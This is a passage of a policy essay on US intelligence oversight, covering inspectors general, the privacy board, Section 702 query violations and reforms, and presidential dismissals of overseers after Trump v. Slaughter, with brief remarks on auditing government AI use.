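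Agencies can easily accept recommendations but leave the hard ones undone for years. Fine had found that the lawyers who checked national security letters in each FBI field office reported to the boss who signed them. When one of these lawyers described a request to 22 others, some said they would approve it for reasons other than its merits. Fine asked the FBI to address the reporting line in 2007, and a year later it still had not settled what to do. The Justice Department had also withdrawn a proposal for handling the data obtained through the letters. Fine thought the proposal did too little to limit how long the FBI kept the data. Training courses and a new database came much faster, since they took no power or data away from anyone.

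A closed recommendation may mean only that the agency has written a new policy. The FBI adopted the Woods Procedures to remedy inaccurate applications, but nearly two decades later it was not following them. The audit's last open recommendation was still open in 2023 because the FBI could not show that supervisors did more than sign a form. Horowitz had learned that a new policy was not enough, and he refused to fully close the main recommendation from the Page review until later compliance checks showed that the new procedures worked.

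Sinnar suggests that some IGs may avoid proposing the strongest reforms to stay on working terms with the agency. A high acceptance rate for recommendations could therefore mean that the agency is cooperative or that the IG asked for little. Counting violations again after the reforms is more useful than tracking acceptance rates.

### Finding facts and stopping programmes

| Practice | Began | IG reported | What changed | Outside pressure |
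|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA interrogations | After September 2001 | May 2004; public in 2009 | Legal approval lapsed, then returned | Little at first; later a public records request |
| Warrantless surveillance | 2001 | July 2009 | Little; the collection already had a new legal basis | Press exposure; Congress ordered the review |
| Exigent letters | March 2003 | March 2007 | The FBI banned them | Congress ordered the review and held a hearing |
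| Inaccurate surveillance applications | Errors known by 2000 | December 2019 and March 2020 | New forms, training and audits | Orders from the surveillance court |

In each case the IGs established facts that outsiders could not, and the FBI reviews led to better procedures. But IGs rarely stopped a programme that leaders wanted. The exigent letters are the only practice here that clearly ended because of an IG, and they were one unit's shortcut, which no president had chosen. The FBI's leaders kept other ways of getting the phone records they wanted. When a president had approved a programme, as Bush did with warrantless surveillance, the IGs could document it but not end it.

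This fits Schlanger's prediction that review will tidy up a programme but leave it in place. Supporters of presidential control also have a reason to value IGs, because the FBI's director learned from them that his agents were breaking his own rules.

An inspector general with access to usage logs could compare a sample of a targeting model's recommendations with the evidence behind them, as the auditors did with surveillance applications. A few hundred records might be enough to expose a serious problem. But in these cases, the reports came years after the practice began, which may be too slow for frontier AI.

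Congress could try to fix this by letting IGs halt a programme. Huppee notes that their influence comes mostly from publicity, Congress and referrals to law enforcement, not from formal powers. Sinnar thinks the lack of enforcement power almost certainly helps them criticise freely. The power to halt a programme would also make it more tempting to fill the job with a loyalist, a problem Katyal conceded for powerful posts in general.

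## What privacy boards and compliance offices changed in surveillance

Inspectors general mostly reported on surveillance years after it began. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) and the agencies' compliance offices work on programmes that are still running, so they have a better chance of changing them.

### Two reports in 2014

Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 revealed that the NSA was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls, including the numbers, times and lengths. The NSA relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act for legal authority, and the surveillance court had approved the collection. A bipartisan group of senators asked the privacy board to investigate.

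The board published its report on 23 January 2014, and its chairman presented it to the House Judiciary Committee twelve days later (Medine's *Statement of David Medine* (2014)). The members all agreed that the programme had "not proven useful in identifying unknown terrorists or terrorist plots", according to *Oversight Board Calls for End of NSA Telephone Records Program* (2014) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group. A majority also concluded that Section 215 did not permit the collection. The board made 12 recommendations, including ending the programme and changing how the surveillance court worked.

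The board's unanimous finding was probably the more valuable one, because it addressed whether the programme was worth having. Schlanger complained that reviewers rarely ask this about lawful programmes. The board could also check the NSA's claims against classified files that most members of Congress never see.

President Obama could have ended the programme himself. He said in January 2014 that he wanted to replace it, but his administration kept asking the court to renew it while Congress worked on a bill. In May 2015, with Section 215 about to expire, a federal appeals court ruled that the section did not authorise the programme. Congress ended the bulk collection the next month in the USA FREEDOM Act.

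In the Brennan Center's *Brief of Members of Congress as Amici Curiae* (2025), eleven members of Congress called the board's report "instrumental" in that decision. They were supporting two board members whom President Trump had dismissed, so they had a reason to stress the board's influence. But senators did cite the board's finding on usefulness in the debate. The board gave legislators facts they could trust, in a process that the leak started and Congress finished.

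The board's other 2014 report covered Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which since 2008 has let the government make American companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The report gave the public its first comprehensive description of the programme. The board did not consider the programme bulk collection, because the agencies choose individual targets. It concluded unanimously that the programme would be a "relatively poor vehicle to repress domestic dissent", though it acknowledged that the collection inevitably picks up many Americans' messages.

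The board recommended tightening the rules for Section 702 rather than ending it. By early 2015 the administration had accepted nearly all of those recommendations but had still not shut down the phone programme. The executive was much more willing to accept advice that left a programme in place.

### Later recommendations

The board also reviewed surveillance under Executive Order 12333, the general charter for intelligence work. The surveillance court does not supervise most of this surveillance. One report described a bulk collection programme at the CIA. Senators Ron Wyden and Martin Heinrich, who sat on the Senate intelligence committee, wrote in 2021 that the CIA had withheld the programme's full extent from the committee until the board reported it.

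In a document dated 2020, the board's staff recommended that CIA analysts write down their reasons for searching for information about Americans, so that auditors could check them. The CIA declassified the recommendation in February 2022 at the senators' request. At a public hearing the next month, Wyden asked the CIA's director, William Burns, to adopt it. Burns promised to do so within six months, and a year later he testified that the CIA had. The CIA might have acted anyway, but the sequence suggests that the recommendation had more effect once a senator could ask about it in public.

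In September 2023 the board published a second report on Section 702, which Congress was about to consider renewing. The report made 26 recommendations, 19 from a majority of the board and seven from two members who wrote separately. The members' brief says that Congress put almost half of the recommendations into the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) of April 2024, but its table lists ten, some of which Congress adopted only in part.

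Several of the ten changes strengthened audits of the FBI, and one required the government to release significant surveillance court opinions within 180 days. Another expanded the government's powers by allowing agencies to use Section 702 data to vet foreigners who want to travel to the United States. The board's chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, had proposed in testimony that the surveillance court review the terms agencies use to search for information about Americans, but Congress did not adopt this reform. A broader proposal to require warrants failed in the House on a tied vote.

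### The NSA's own offices

The NSA appointed its first director of compliance in 2009, after it admitted to the surveillance court that it had been searching phone records in ways the court had forbidden. By 2013 about 300 people worked on compliance at the agency. Compliance staff train analysts, build legal limits into software, and report violations, which go to the Justice Department and the court. In January 2014, after the Snowden leaks, the agency added a civil liberties and privacy office, which advises the NSA's director on whether a programme intrudes too much even if it is lawful.

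The compliance system works well by its own measures. The NSA began requiring prior approval for every search for an American well before the FBI did. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), written by the board's staff, found that at least 99.82 per cent of the NSA's targeting from 2021 to 2024 followed the rules. This rate measures how often the agency followed its rules, so an agency with permissive rules can score very highly.

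The NSA gave up one valued kind of collection in 2017, when it stopped gathering messages that mentioned a target but were not sent to or from one. In 2016 it had told the surveillance court that analysts had been improperly searching some of the data, and the court delayed its yearly approval of Section 702. Congress at first left the NSA a way to resume the collection, then removed that option in 2024. Internal reporting started the change, but the agency also needed the court's approval. There is no comparable public case for the civil liberties office, though advice that leaders take in private would leave little trace.

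### How the FBI's searches went wrong

The FBI receives the communications of about 3 per cent of Section 702 targets, those relevant to its own national security investigations. Agents can search this data for an American's name, phone number or email address without a warrant. They must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and design the search so that it does not return much else.

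Agents broke these rules on a large scale. *FBI Section 702 query violations*, a copy of a Wikipedia article on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes more than 70,000 improper searches in March 2017 connected with security checks on people who needed access to FBI buildings. It also reports more than 278,000 improper searches over a later period, with the worst of the problem in late 2020 and early 2021. Agents searched for protesters, members of Congress, journalists and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign without good grounds, according to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026). The centre, a law institute that wants a warrant requirement, also represented the members of Congress in the dismissal case. In April 2022 the surveillance court called the violations "persistent and widespread".

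The FBI's software caused many of the improper searches of Section 702 data. Agents often search several databases at once, and the system included Section 702 data unless they opted out, so many searched it by accident. A "batch" tool also let them run a long list of terms with one justification. If two phone numbers in a list of fifty don't meet the search standard, auditors count all fifty searches as improper. The totals are therefore a better measure of how many searches broke the rules than of how many bad decisions agents made.

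### What the FBI changed

The main changes came over three years:

- In June 2021 the FBI began requiring a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 terms or more. It extended this to all batches in September 2023.
- In summer 2021 it changed the default, so that agents had to opt in to searching Section 702 data.
- In 2022 it required annual training, and special approval for searches involving politicians, journalists or religious figures.
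- In June 2023 it set escalating penalties for agents who break the rules. That year it also began considering compliance in the reviews that affect field office leaders' bonuses and promotions.
- From September 2023 agents had to write down their reasons before searching for an American. Previously they could do so afterwards, as long as they had not yet read the messages.
- In April 2024 Congress required a supervisor or lawyer to approve every search for an American, and the Justice Department to audit each one within 180 days. It also banned searches that look only for evidence of a crime, with narrow exceptions.

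Much of the 2024 law turned existing FBI policy into statute, which mattered because the FBI could drop rules that remained only policy. For example, the FBI had required approval before searches on people connected with American universities. Congress left that rule out of the law, and the FBI dropped it.

### What the figures can show

The best-known figure is a 93 per cent fall in the FBI's searches for Americans after it changed the default. The FBI ran about 3.17 million such searches in the first half of 2021 and only about 223,000 in the second half. These totals don't show how much the new default achieved, because nearly all the searches in the first half came from a few huge batches that one user ran to find possible victims of a Russian cyber threat. The FBI also began requiring a lawyer's approval for large batches in June.

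The later annual figures count each search term once, however many times agents used it, while the half-year figures seem to count searches. The two sets of figures therefore should not be joined into one trend. The PCLOB staff give these annual totals, for years that run from December to November:

| Year | FBI search terms for Americans | What changed during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 | Special approval for sensitive searches |
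| 2023 | 57,094 | Penalties, prior written reasons, approval for all batches |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Approval and audit of every search, from April |
| 2025 | 7,413 | The FBI began counting uses of a filter tool |

The total fell by 87 per cent between 2023 and 2025, but it rose by about a third in 2025. Searches involving politicians, journalists, religious figures and similar groups rose from 227 to 839 that year, and batch searches rose from 673 to 3,486. The FBI suggested that its operational needs had grown and that agents had become used to the rules, but it had not formally studied either increase.

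Searches made only to find evidence of a crime rose from 114 in 2024 to 1,081 in 2025, despite the ban. The FBI can still run them to meet its duties to disclose evidence in court cases, and it said those duties had grown. The 2025 figure may also count some searches more than once.

The filter is a more serious problem for the figures. From 2014, an FBI system let agents filter search results to show only one participant's messages. The FBI did not treat this as a new search, so it required no reason or approval and did not count the uses. Justice Department staff noticed the tool on a routine visit to a field office in August 2024. In February 2025 they decided that using it was a search under the rules, told the surveillance court, and had the FBI switch it off. The FBI later rebuilt the tool to record each use and turned it back on.

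The overseers found this themselves, without a leak, and the FBI fixed it within months of their decision. But the overseers had missed it for years. Goitein (2026), who directs the Brennan Center's work on national security, told Congress that nobody knows how many searches agents made this way or how many broke the rules.

The PCLOB staff thought the filter probably posed minimal risk to privacy, because it nearly always showed agents a subset of messages they had already found. This is reasonable if the first search was for the same American, but less reassuring if an agent searched for a foreign target and then used the filter to pull out one American's messages. The rules exist largely to control that kind of search for an American's messages.

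The filter existed throughout, so its absence from the earlier counts does not by itself explain the fall in ordinary searches. Agents could have switched to it as ordinary searches became more trouble, but no public figures show whether they did.

Compliance rates have a similar weakness. Justice Department auditors found that 98.66 per cent of the FBI's searches for Americans followed all the rules in the year after the 2024 law. The Senate Republican Leader's office used the figure to argue for renewal in *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse*, quoting an editorial that counted only 18 searches without enough factual basis. The auditors checked every search that the FBI identified as for an American, a far better method than the sampling they used before. But they could not check searches that the FBI's systems did not record, and the older samples are too uneven to compare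 fairly with the new figure. In one six-month period, a single analyst's misunderstanding raised the error rate from 1.61 to 5.29 per cent.

Agents may also have become too cautious. Justice Department officials suggested that the paperwork, constant audits and fear of punishment discourage some proper searches. They had heard that agents were reading through the data by hand instead. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, discussed this concern in a favourable account of the staff report. The fall in searches is good evidence that the rules changed agents' behaviour, but weaker evidence that the rules stopped only improper searches, because nobody has systematically studied the cause.

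### What forced the change

The Justice Department's auditors found most of the violations, including the improper batch searches and the searches for prominent people. Those findings had consequences because the surveillance court must approve the agencies' procedures every year and can demand changes before it does. The court had already rebuked the FBI in 2019.

The renewal deadline probably mattered more for the later reforms than for the earlier ones. The FBI changed the default setting when the court was the more pressing concern, more than two years before the statute was due to expire at the end of 2023. It introduced the penalties and the requirement to give written reasons beforehand within about six months of the deadline. This is an inference from the timing, and none of these sources separates the deadline's effect from the court's. CyberScoop quotes Glenn Gerstell, a former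 NSA general counsel, as saying the 2024 reforms had "a dramatic effect", but the FBI had already adopted many of them by then.

This history supports Metzger's argument that internal and external checks depend on each other. The court got its facts from the auditors, who relied on the court and Congress for leverage. The history also shows the limits of both kinds of check, because the court kept approving the programme while the violations continued.

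### The statute lapses

In 2024 Congress extended Section 702 for only two years, so it had to act again by April 2026. For months it passed short extensions, as Guariglia describes in *The 702 Ultimatum* (2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. In June a House vote to extend the law failed, and the law headed for its first lapse, as DiMolfetta reported in *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight* (2026). The law expired at midnight on 12 June.

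Congress let Section 702 lapse for reasons beyond punishing the agencies for breaking rules. According to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026), Democrats had opposed an extension since Trump chose Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies; Pulte, a housing official, had publicly accused the president's opponents of mortgage fraud. Members also disagreed about warrants, and EPIC (2026) accused congressional leaders of blocking votes on any reform.

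The collection did not stop, because on 17 March the surveillance court had approved the programme's procedures for another year, allowing it to continue until March 2027. Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) explains that this yearly approval does not extend the statute itself. In November, EPIC described the court's order as the only legal document keeping the programme running. Congress's strongest threat, letting the power expire, therefore takes effect about nine months late.

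### The ruling the government has not released

The court's ruling of 17 March remains secret. According to The American Prospect (2026), The New York Times reported on 9 April that the judge had objected to tools that analysts use to process raw messages. Four days later, Wyden (2026) told colleagues in a letter that the court had "found major compliance problems". He sits on the intelligence committee, which gives him much better access to such rulings than outsiders have.

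The Brennan Center also concluded from the press reports that the FBI had been using a second filter, seemingly with the Justice Department's approval, and that the NSA and the CIA had similar tools. If so, the 2025 totals for all three agencies are incomplete, and the Justice Department's auditors either missed the problem or accepted it. The public cannot yet check any of this, and nobody outside the government knows how often analysts used the tools or whether anyone abused them.

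The privacy board's 2026 report does not settle the question. Its staff published it on 2 April, two weeks after the ruling, but it covers the procedures the court approved in 2025. The board had only one member left, too few to vote on the report, start new projects or widen existing ones. The staff concluded that the 2024 reforms had so far been good for privacy, but warned that they had too little data for a full assessment.

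The dispute about filters also matters for AI. The agencies define a query as the use of terms to retrieve stored information, but for years they failed to apply that definition to selections from a drop-down menu. A model that summarises intercepted messages, or picks out the people who seem important, could show an analyst an American's messages without anyone typing a name. EPIC says the government wants to use AI on Section 702 data. Before auditors could count queries by such a model, someone would have to decide which of its actions are queries.

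The Justice Department gave Congress the classified ruling, and the public was supposed to get it in time to inform the Senate's debate on renewal. According to *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, Wyden read into the Congressional Record a letter telling the acting attorney general that the government was expected to release the ruling within 15 days. The government did not do so. The 180-day limit, which the board had recommended in 2023 and Congress had made law, passed on 13 September.

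Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff then demanded an explanation by 6 November, according to VPNLab.io's *Senators* (2026), which summarises a report in WIRED. EPIC had requested the ruling under the Freedom of Information Act in October. The intelligence director's office agreed to handle the request quickly but then stopped replying, and EPIC sued on 24 November, as Rijo reported in *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (2026).

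## Whether overseers survive conflict with the president

President Trump dismissed the privacy board's three Democratic members in January 2025 (Hendrix, 2025, *Watching the Watchers*), which is the main reason it was down to one member in 2026. Dismissal is the most visible way to disable an overseer, but a president or agency head can also leave posts empty, withhold money, refuse access to records or close an office. The Trump administration has used several of these methods since 2025, and some earlier presidents used them too.

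### Inspectors general and the 30-day rule

On 24 January 2025, in the first week of his second term, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, by the usual press count. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, they received two-sentence emails citing "changing priorities", and agency heads then cut off their access to buildings, networks and devices. The law has required presidents since 2008 to notify Congress 30 days before removing an inspector general, and since 2022 to include detailed reasons for each removal. Trump sent no notice and gave no individual reasons.

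Eight of the dismissed officials sued, led by Robert Storch, the Pentagon's inspector general. On 24 September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes refused to reinstate them, although she thought Trump had almost undoubtedly broken the law. To be reinstated, they had to show irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later remedy such as back pay could not repair. She reasoned that they had lost at most 30 days of work, and that Trump could lawfully dismiss them again after sending the required notice. He could also have put them on leave in the meantime.

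Reyes wrote that the plaintiffs may have "deserved better from their government". At a hearing in March she had been uneasy about letting a president break the law without consequence, but so far there have been almost no consequences. She postponed deciding whether the plaintiffs could get other remedies until the Supreme Court had decided *Slaughter*. In July 2026 she told both sides to prepare requests for a final ruling without a trial.

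The ruling exposes a flaw in the 30-day rule. Congress wanted time to object before an inspector general left, so it lost the most when Trump skipped the notice. But it was the dismissed officials who sued, and they could claim only their own losses. A group of senators filed a brief supporting them. Eric Soskin, whom Trump had dismissed as the Transportation Department's inspector general, filed one supporting the government.

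Following the rule doesn't protect an inspector general much either. In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, found the complaint credible and urgent. The law required the acting Director of National Intelligence to send it to Congress within seven days, but he held it back after consulting the Justice Department. On 9 September Atkinson told the House intelligence committee that the complaint existed. Two days later the White House released military aid it had been withholding from Ukraine, and the House impeached Trump that December.

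Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020 because of his report. He gave Congress the required 30 days' notice, but put Atkinson on leave immediately. The report probably helped to constrain the president, although Congress was already asking about the aid. In February 2025, Paul Martin, the inspector general of the foreign aid agency USAID, warned that the administration's freeze on aid had put $489 million of food at risk of spoiling or being diverted. The White House dismissed him the next day without giving a reason.

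### Reagan's dismissals in 1981

Trump defended the January 2025 dismissals of inspectors general as common practice, and there is one precedent. When Ronald Reagan took office in January 1981, he dismissed all of the roughly 15 inspectors general he had inherited. He told Congress that he needed the "fullest confidence" in the people who held these posts. Members of both parties objected because Congress had created most of the posts only two or three years earlier, and Reagan rehired five of the officials.

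The law at the time required a president to give Congress his reasons but set no waiting period, so Reagan did not break any rule about notice. After 1981, incoming presidents generally left inspectors general in place. The 2025 dismissals broke both that custom and the statute, and objections from Congress achieved less than they had in 1981. Senators Chuck Grassley and Dick Durbin, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, wrote to ask for the reasons. Trump did not reinstate the dismissed officials, and between March and May 2025 he nominated successors to four of the eight who had sued.

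Replacing an inspector general does not necessarily end independent work, as D'Esposito showed at the Labor Department. At the Pentagon, however, Moring froze the proposal to evaluate the boat strikes.

### The privacy board loses its quorum

The privacy board was easier to disable because it needs at least three members to do its work, as EPIC (2025) noted in protesting the firing of Democratic members. On 21 January 2025 a White House personnel official emailed two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, and told them to resign within two days or be dismissed. Both refused and were dismissed. They then sued, arguing that the only purpose of the dismissals was to deny the board a quorum and deprive Congress of information, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*.

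Judge Reggie Walton ruled for them on 21 May 2025. The statute does not expressly limit the president's power to dismiss members, but Walton held that Congress had created an independent body and had implied such a limit. He ordered the board to treat both men as members. On 1 July the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, suspended his order while the government appealed. The judges thought the government would probably win, because senior officers normally serve at the president's pleasure unless a statute clearly provides otherwise. They also thought that forcing a president to work with senior officers he has removed causes him irreparable harm.

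The dispute is mostly about what Congress meant in 2007. A 2004 law had placed the board inside the president's own office and said its members served at the president's pleasure. In 2007 one member resigned over White House edits to the board's first annual report, and Congress then made the board an independent agency and dropped that phrase. MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025) reports the Justice Department's argument that Congress would have spelled out a removal restriction if it had meant to create one. The members of Congress who support LeBlanc and Felten reply that letting the president dismiss board members at will would undo the 2007 reforms. The department's argument is simpler, but it is hard to see why Congress dropped the phrase if it wanted to change nothing.

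In October 2025 the appeals court put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter* (Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025)). The delay meant that Felten could not regain his seat even if he won, because his term had expired and he could have stayed on only until 29 January 2026. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028. If he wins and joins the one member who was left this spring, the board will still be one member short of a quorum.

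*Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the court to side with the board on 13 November 2026, when the appeal still seemed to be undecided. Four days later, a panel of the same court considered Trump's removal of members from two obscure boards and what *Slaughter* means for them, according to *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026).

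### Empty posts

A president can get the same result by appointing nobody. After Congress rebuilt the privacy board in 2007, it had no members until August 2012 and no full-time chairman until May 2013, a month before the first Snowden stories. It lacked a quorum again from early 2017 until October 2018. The Pentagon had no Senate-confirmed inspector general from January 2016 until late 2022, and the CIA had none from 2015 to 2021. Presidents of both parties and the Senate share the blame for these gaps.

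Vacancies weaken a board more than an inspector general's office. An acting inspector general can still issue critical reports, as Stebbins did on Hegseth's Signal chat. But an acting official who wants the permanent job, or who can be replaced in a day, has reasons to be careful. Understaffing similarly weakens lower-level offices, such as the Pentagon's responsible-AI office.

### Money, closure and access

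In September 2025 the White House budget office refused to release the coming year's funding for the council of inspectors general, which trains their staff, investigates complaints against them and hosts many of their websites. The council's site for publishing reports went offline on 1 October. A budget office spokesman said that inspectors general had become corrupt and partisan. After Republican senators Chuck Grassley and Susan Collins objected, the office released part of the money.

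This method did not interfere with any particular investigation, and the council kept working, but it affected every inspector general at once and required no notice to Congress. The episode also supports Metzger's argument, because pressure from senators who control spending got results that the dismissed inspectors general could not get in court.

The Department of Homeland Security went further in March 2025, when it announced that it was eliminating nearly all the jobs in three offices that handled complaints about its treatment of immigrants and others. One was the civil liberties office that Schlanger once led. A spokeswoman called the offices "internal adversaries" that slowed operations. Congress had created all three by statute, and advocacy groups sued. The department then told the court that it would keep the offices and carry out their legal duties, which it could try to do with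 far fewer people.

The civil liberties office had a weak record on national security even when it was fully staffed, so its staff losses may have weakened oversight less than their size suggests. But the office also took complaints from the public, which cannot lead to investigations if nobody has time to read them. If Homeland Security used a model to choose people for detention, this office would have been an obvious place to report the model's mistakes.

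An overseer can also keep its staff and budget but lose access to records. In 2010 the FBI began withholding some records from the Justice Department's inspector general, including grand jury material and wiretap information. The Office of Legal Counsel largely upheld the restrictions in 2015, and Congress did not settle the matter until the end of 2016. So it took about six years to enforce the inspector general's clear right to "all records", even though both parties supported it.

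Disputes of this kind have continued, as Cuffari's complaint of obstruction at Homeland Security shows. In August 2026 agencies were refusing to give a watchdog information about DOGE, the cost-cutting team that Trump created in 2025, according to a headline in Government Executive. Newhouse (2026) reported in the same outlet, in *Key oversight and federal workforce nominees confirmed by Senate*, that several newly confirmed officials would lead agencies that the administration had shrunk or otherwise weakened. Much of the evidence an overseer needs is now in databases, so an agency can block an audit by not giving the auditors an account. It can withhold an AI model's usage logs in the same way.

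### What *Slaughter* decided

The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026 that Congress may not stop the president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had let Congress restrict such dismissals. The commission writes binding rules, judges cases against companies and sues them in federal court, and the majority had no doubt that these were executive powers. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions at will.

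The Supreme Court did not fully define executive power, but it said that an agency exercises such power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties. It also noted that some offices may have no executive power, and it left open the status of specialist courts such as the Tax Court. On the same day, it treated the Federal Reserve as a special case because of the Federal Reserve's history, and by five votes to four it allowed Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, to stay in her job while her lawsuit continues (Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026)).

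There is a good argument that the privacy board is one of the offices without executive power, because it reads files, advises and publishes reports, and cannot order a company or citizen to do anything. *Slaughter* cited a passage from *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) in which the Court compared gathering and publishing information to work that Congress could give to its own committees. But the appeals court may never reach this question, because it can rule against LeBlanc by finding that the 2007 statute contains no removal protection. Congress would then have to add an express protection before a court could decide the question.

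Inspectors general are a harder case. Their audits resemble the privacy board's reviews, but they also subpoena companies, and their agents investigate crimes and can make arrests. Because these are powers over private parties, a court might well find that inspectors general exercise executive power. However, the Inspector General Act does not limit the president's reasons for dismissing them. It requires only advance notice and an explanation, so a court could uphold that requirement even if it accepted that the president may dismiss inspectors general at will. The administration denies that Congress may impose even the notice requirement, and Reyes may have to decide the issue in *Storch*.

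If judges keep to this test, the more power Congress gives a watchdog over companies, such as the power to demand an AI supplier's logs, the easier it will be to argue that the president must be able to dismiss the watchdog's head.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could respond to *Slaughter* with procedural rules, such as requiring a quorum before an agency may act. A quorum rule could restrain a regulator, because the Senate could leave it unable to act by refusing to confirm the president's nominees. But the same rule would weaken a watchdog, because a president who wants it silent can leave its seats empty, as the privacy board shows. Congress would do better to let the remaining members, or the staff, open inquiries and publish findings without a quorum.

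### Officials lower down

In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court said little about "inferior officers", who have significant legal authority but work under a senior official. In *United States v. Perkins* (1886), a case about a naval cadet engineer, the Court held that Congress may limit the removal of such officers. Most people who test or review AI for an agency are ordinary employees or, at most, inferior officers, so their protection from removal depends more on *Perkins* than on *Slaughter*.

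In the first ruling on the question since *Slaughter*, Judge Michael Nachmanoff held that *Perkins* still applies. The case concerned Mary Comans, the chief financial officer of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), whom the administration dismissed in February 2025. The government argued that *Slaughter* covers anyone with executive power. Nachmanoff concluded that the limit on her removal clearly does not stop the president from doing his constitutional duty.

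Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth (2026), in *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter*, agree with him. Their main argument, which is close to Sunstein's about civil servants, is that the president controls junior officials through their superiors. They still expect the issue to reach the Supreme Court soon. If *Perkins* were overruled, much would depend on whether an official was an officer or an employee, and the test for telling them apart produces odd results. Comans supervised about 450 people and administered a budget of about $45 billion, yet Baker and colleagues considered her status a close question and thought that a few regulations letting her decide certain costs probably made her an officer.

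The same test could divide AI overseers into employees and officers. A tester who measures a model's error rate and sends the results to a manager makes no legally binding decisions, and would probably count as an employee. A chief AI officer who can block an agency from running a high-impact system is more likely to count as an officer because of that power, and so would be easier to dismiss if *Perkins* were overruled.

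### Where a dismissed employee can go

Legal protections also need someone to enforce them. Federal employees normally challenge a dismissal before the Merit Systems Protection Board, and whistleblowers can take complaints of reprisal to the Office of Special Counsel. For a few weeks in early 2025, these two bodies constrained the administration. Trump had dismissed the special counsel, Hampton Dellinger, but a judge had temporarily reinstated him. Dellinger asked the board to halt mass dismissals of probationary workers at the Department of Agriculture, and on 5 March board member Cathy Harris ordered the department to take back nearly 6,000 people for 45 days. The same day, an appeals court allowed Trump to remove Dellinger.

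Harris lost her own case the following year. The day after *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court refused to hear her appeal (Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*). Baker and colleagues report that the board has stopped describing itself as independent, and that the administration has removed tenure protection from the lawyers who draft its decisions. In two cases about immigration judges, the board's remaining members ruled that they cannot hear an appeal from anyone the agency can call an inferior officer. The full Federal Circuit, which reviews the board's decisions, agreed in June to hear a challenge by two immigration judges (Law360's *Full Fed. Circ. To Hear Immigration Judges' Firing Challenge*). CBS News expected the court to consider it this autumn (*Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test*).

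Comans was able to bypass the board because the government had relied only on the Constitution when it dismissed her, and Nachmanoff held that the board's statute does not cover such cases. An agency could prevent a dismissed employee from doing the same by citing poor performance instead.

Intelligence officers have fewer rights, but they have won one ruling. In July a divided panel of the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld an order requiring the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to let officers dismissed for working on diversity and accessibility programmes appeal their dismissals (Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*). The government has asked the full court to review the decision (Law360's *Feds Seek Full 4th Circ. Review Of DEI Firings Row*). An appeal inside the agency does not guarantee that officers get their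 jobs back, but it forces the agency to defend its reason for the dismissal.

### The administration's defence

The administration's main defence is the constitutional argument for presidential control, much of which the Supreme Court has now accepted. Reyes's reasoning also gives this defence some practical support, because contesting an inspector general's dismissal this month protects little if the president can dismiss them next month anyway. The administration can add that it has nominated replacements, some of whom have investigated its own officials.

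The administration's claims that the overseers were obstructive or corrupt are much weaker than its constitutional argument. Some offices probably did slow enforcement, since checking takes time. But the law required reasons for removing each inspector general so that Congress could judge such claims, and the administration gave the same two-word reason for all of them. The constitutional argument also doesn't explain why the administration withheld money from the inspectors general's council and kept records from them, since a president who may choose his own inspectors general doesn't need to do either.

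### Channels that still work

Career staff run many inspectors general's offices and do most of the checking in the others. Justice Department staff had the FBI's filter tool switched off only a few weeks after the mass dismissals, though having a surveillance court to report to helped them.

Reports required by statute are harder for leaders to stop than inquiries an overseer chooses to open. The Pentagon's inspector general published the first report on the Iran war because the law required one, although the appointment came late. An inspector general who finds an especially serious problem can also send the agency head a "seven-day letter," which the head must pass to Congress within seven days. But Atkinson's case showed that an agency head can miss that deadline, and the inspector general may then have to go to Congress directly.

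Whistleblowers can still go to an inspector general or a congressional committee. The law forbids reprisals against them, but the president can now dismiss the people who enforce it. Reporting the misuse of an AI model therefore carries more personal risk than reporting misconduct did in 2019, when the officer who complained about Ukraine could expect the inspector general to stay in office long enough to review the complaint.

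## Whether executive rules on AI bind the executive

Overseers who keep their jobs still need standards to hold agencies to, and for AI most of those standards are rules the executive wrote for itself. President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) in October 2024 to govern AI in national security systems. The White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025 to govern most other federal uses. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which rescinded NSM-25.

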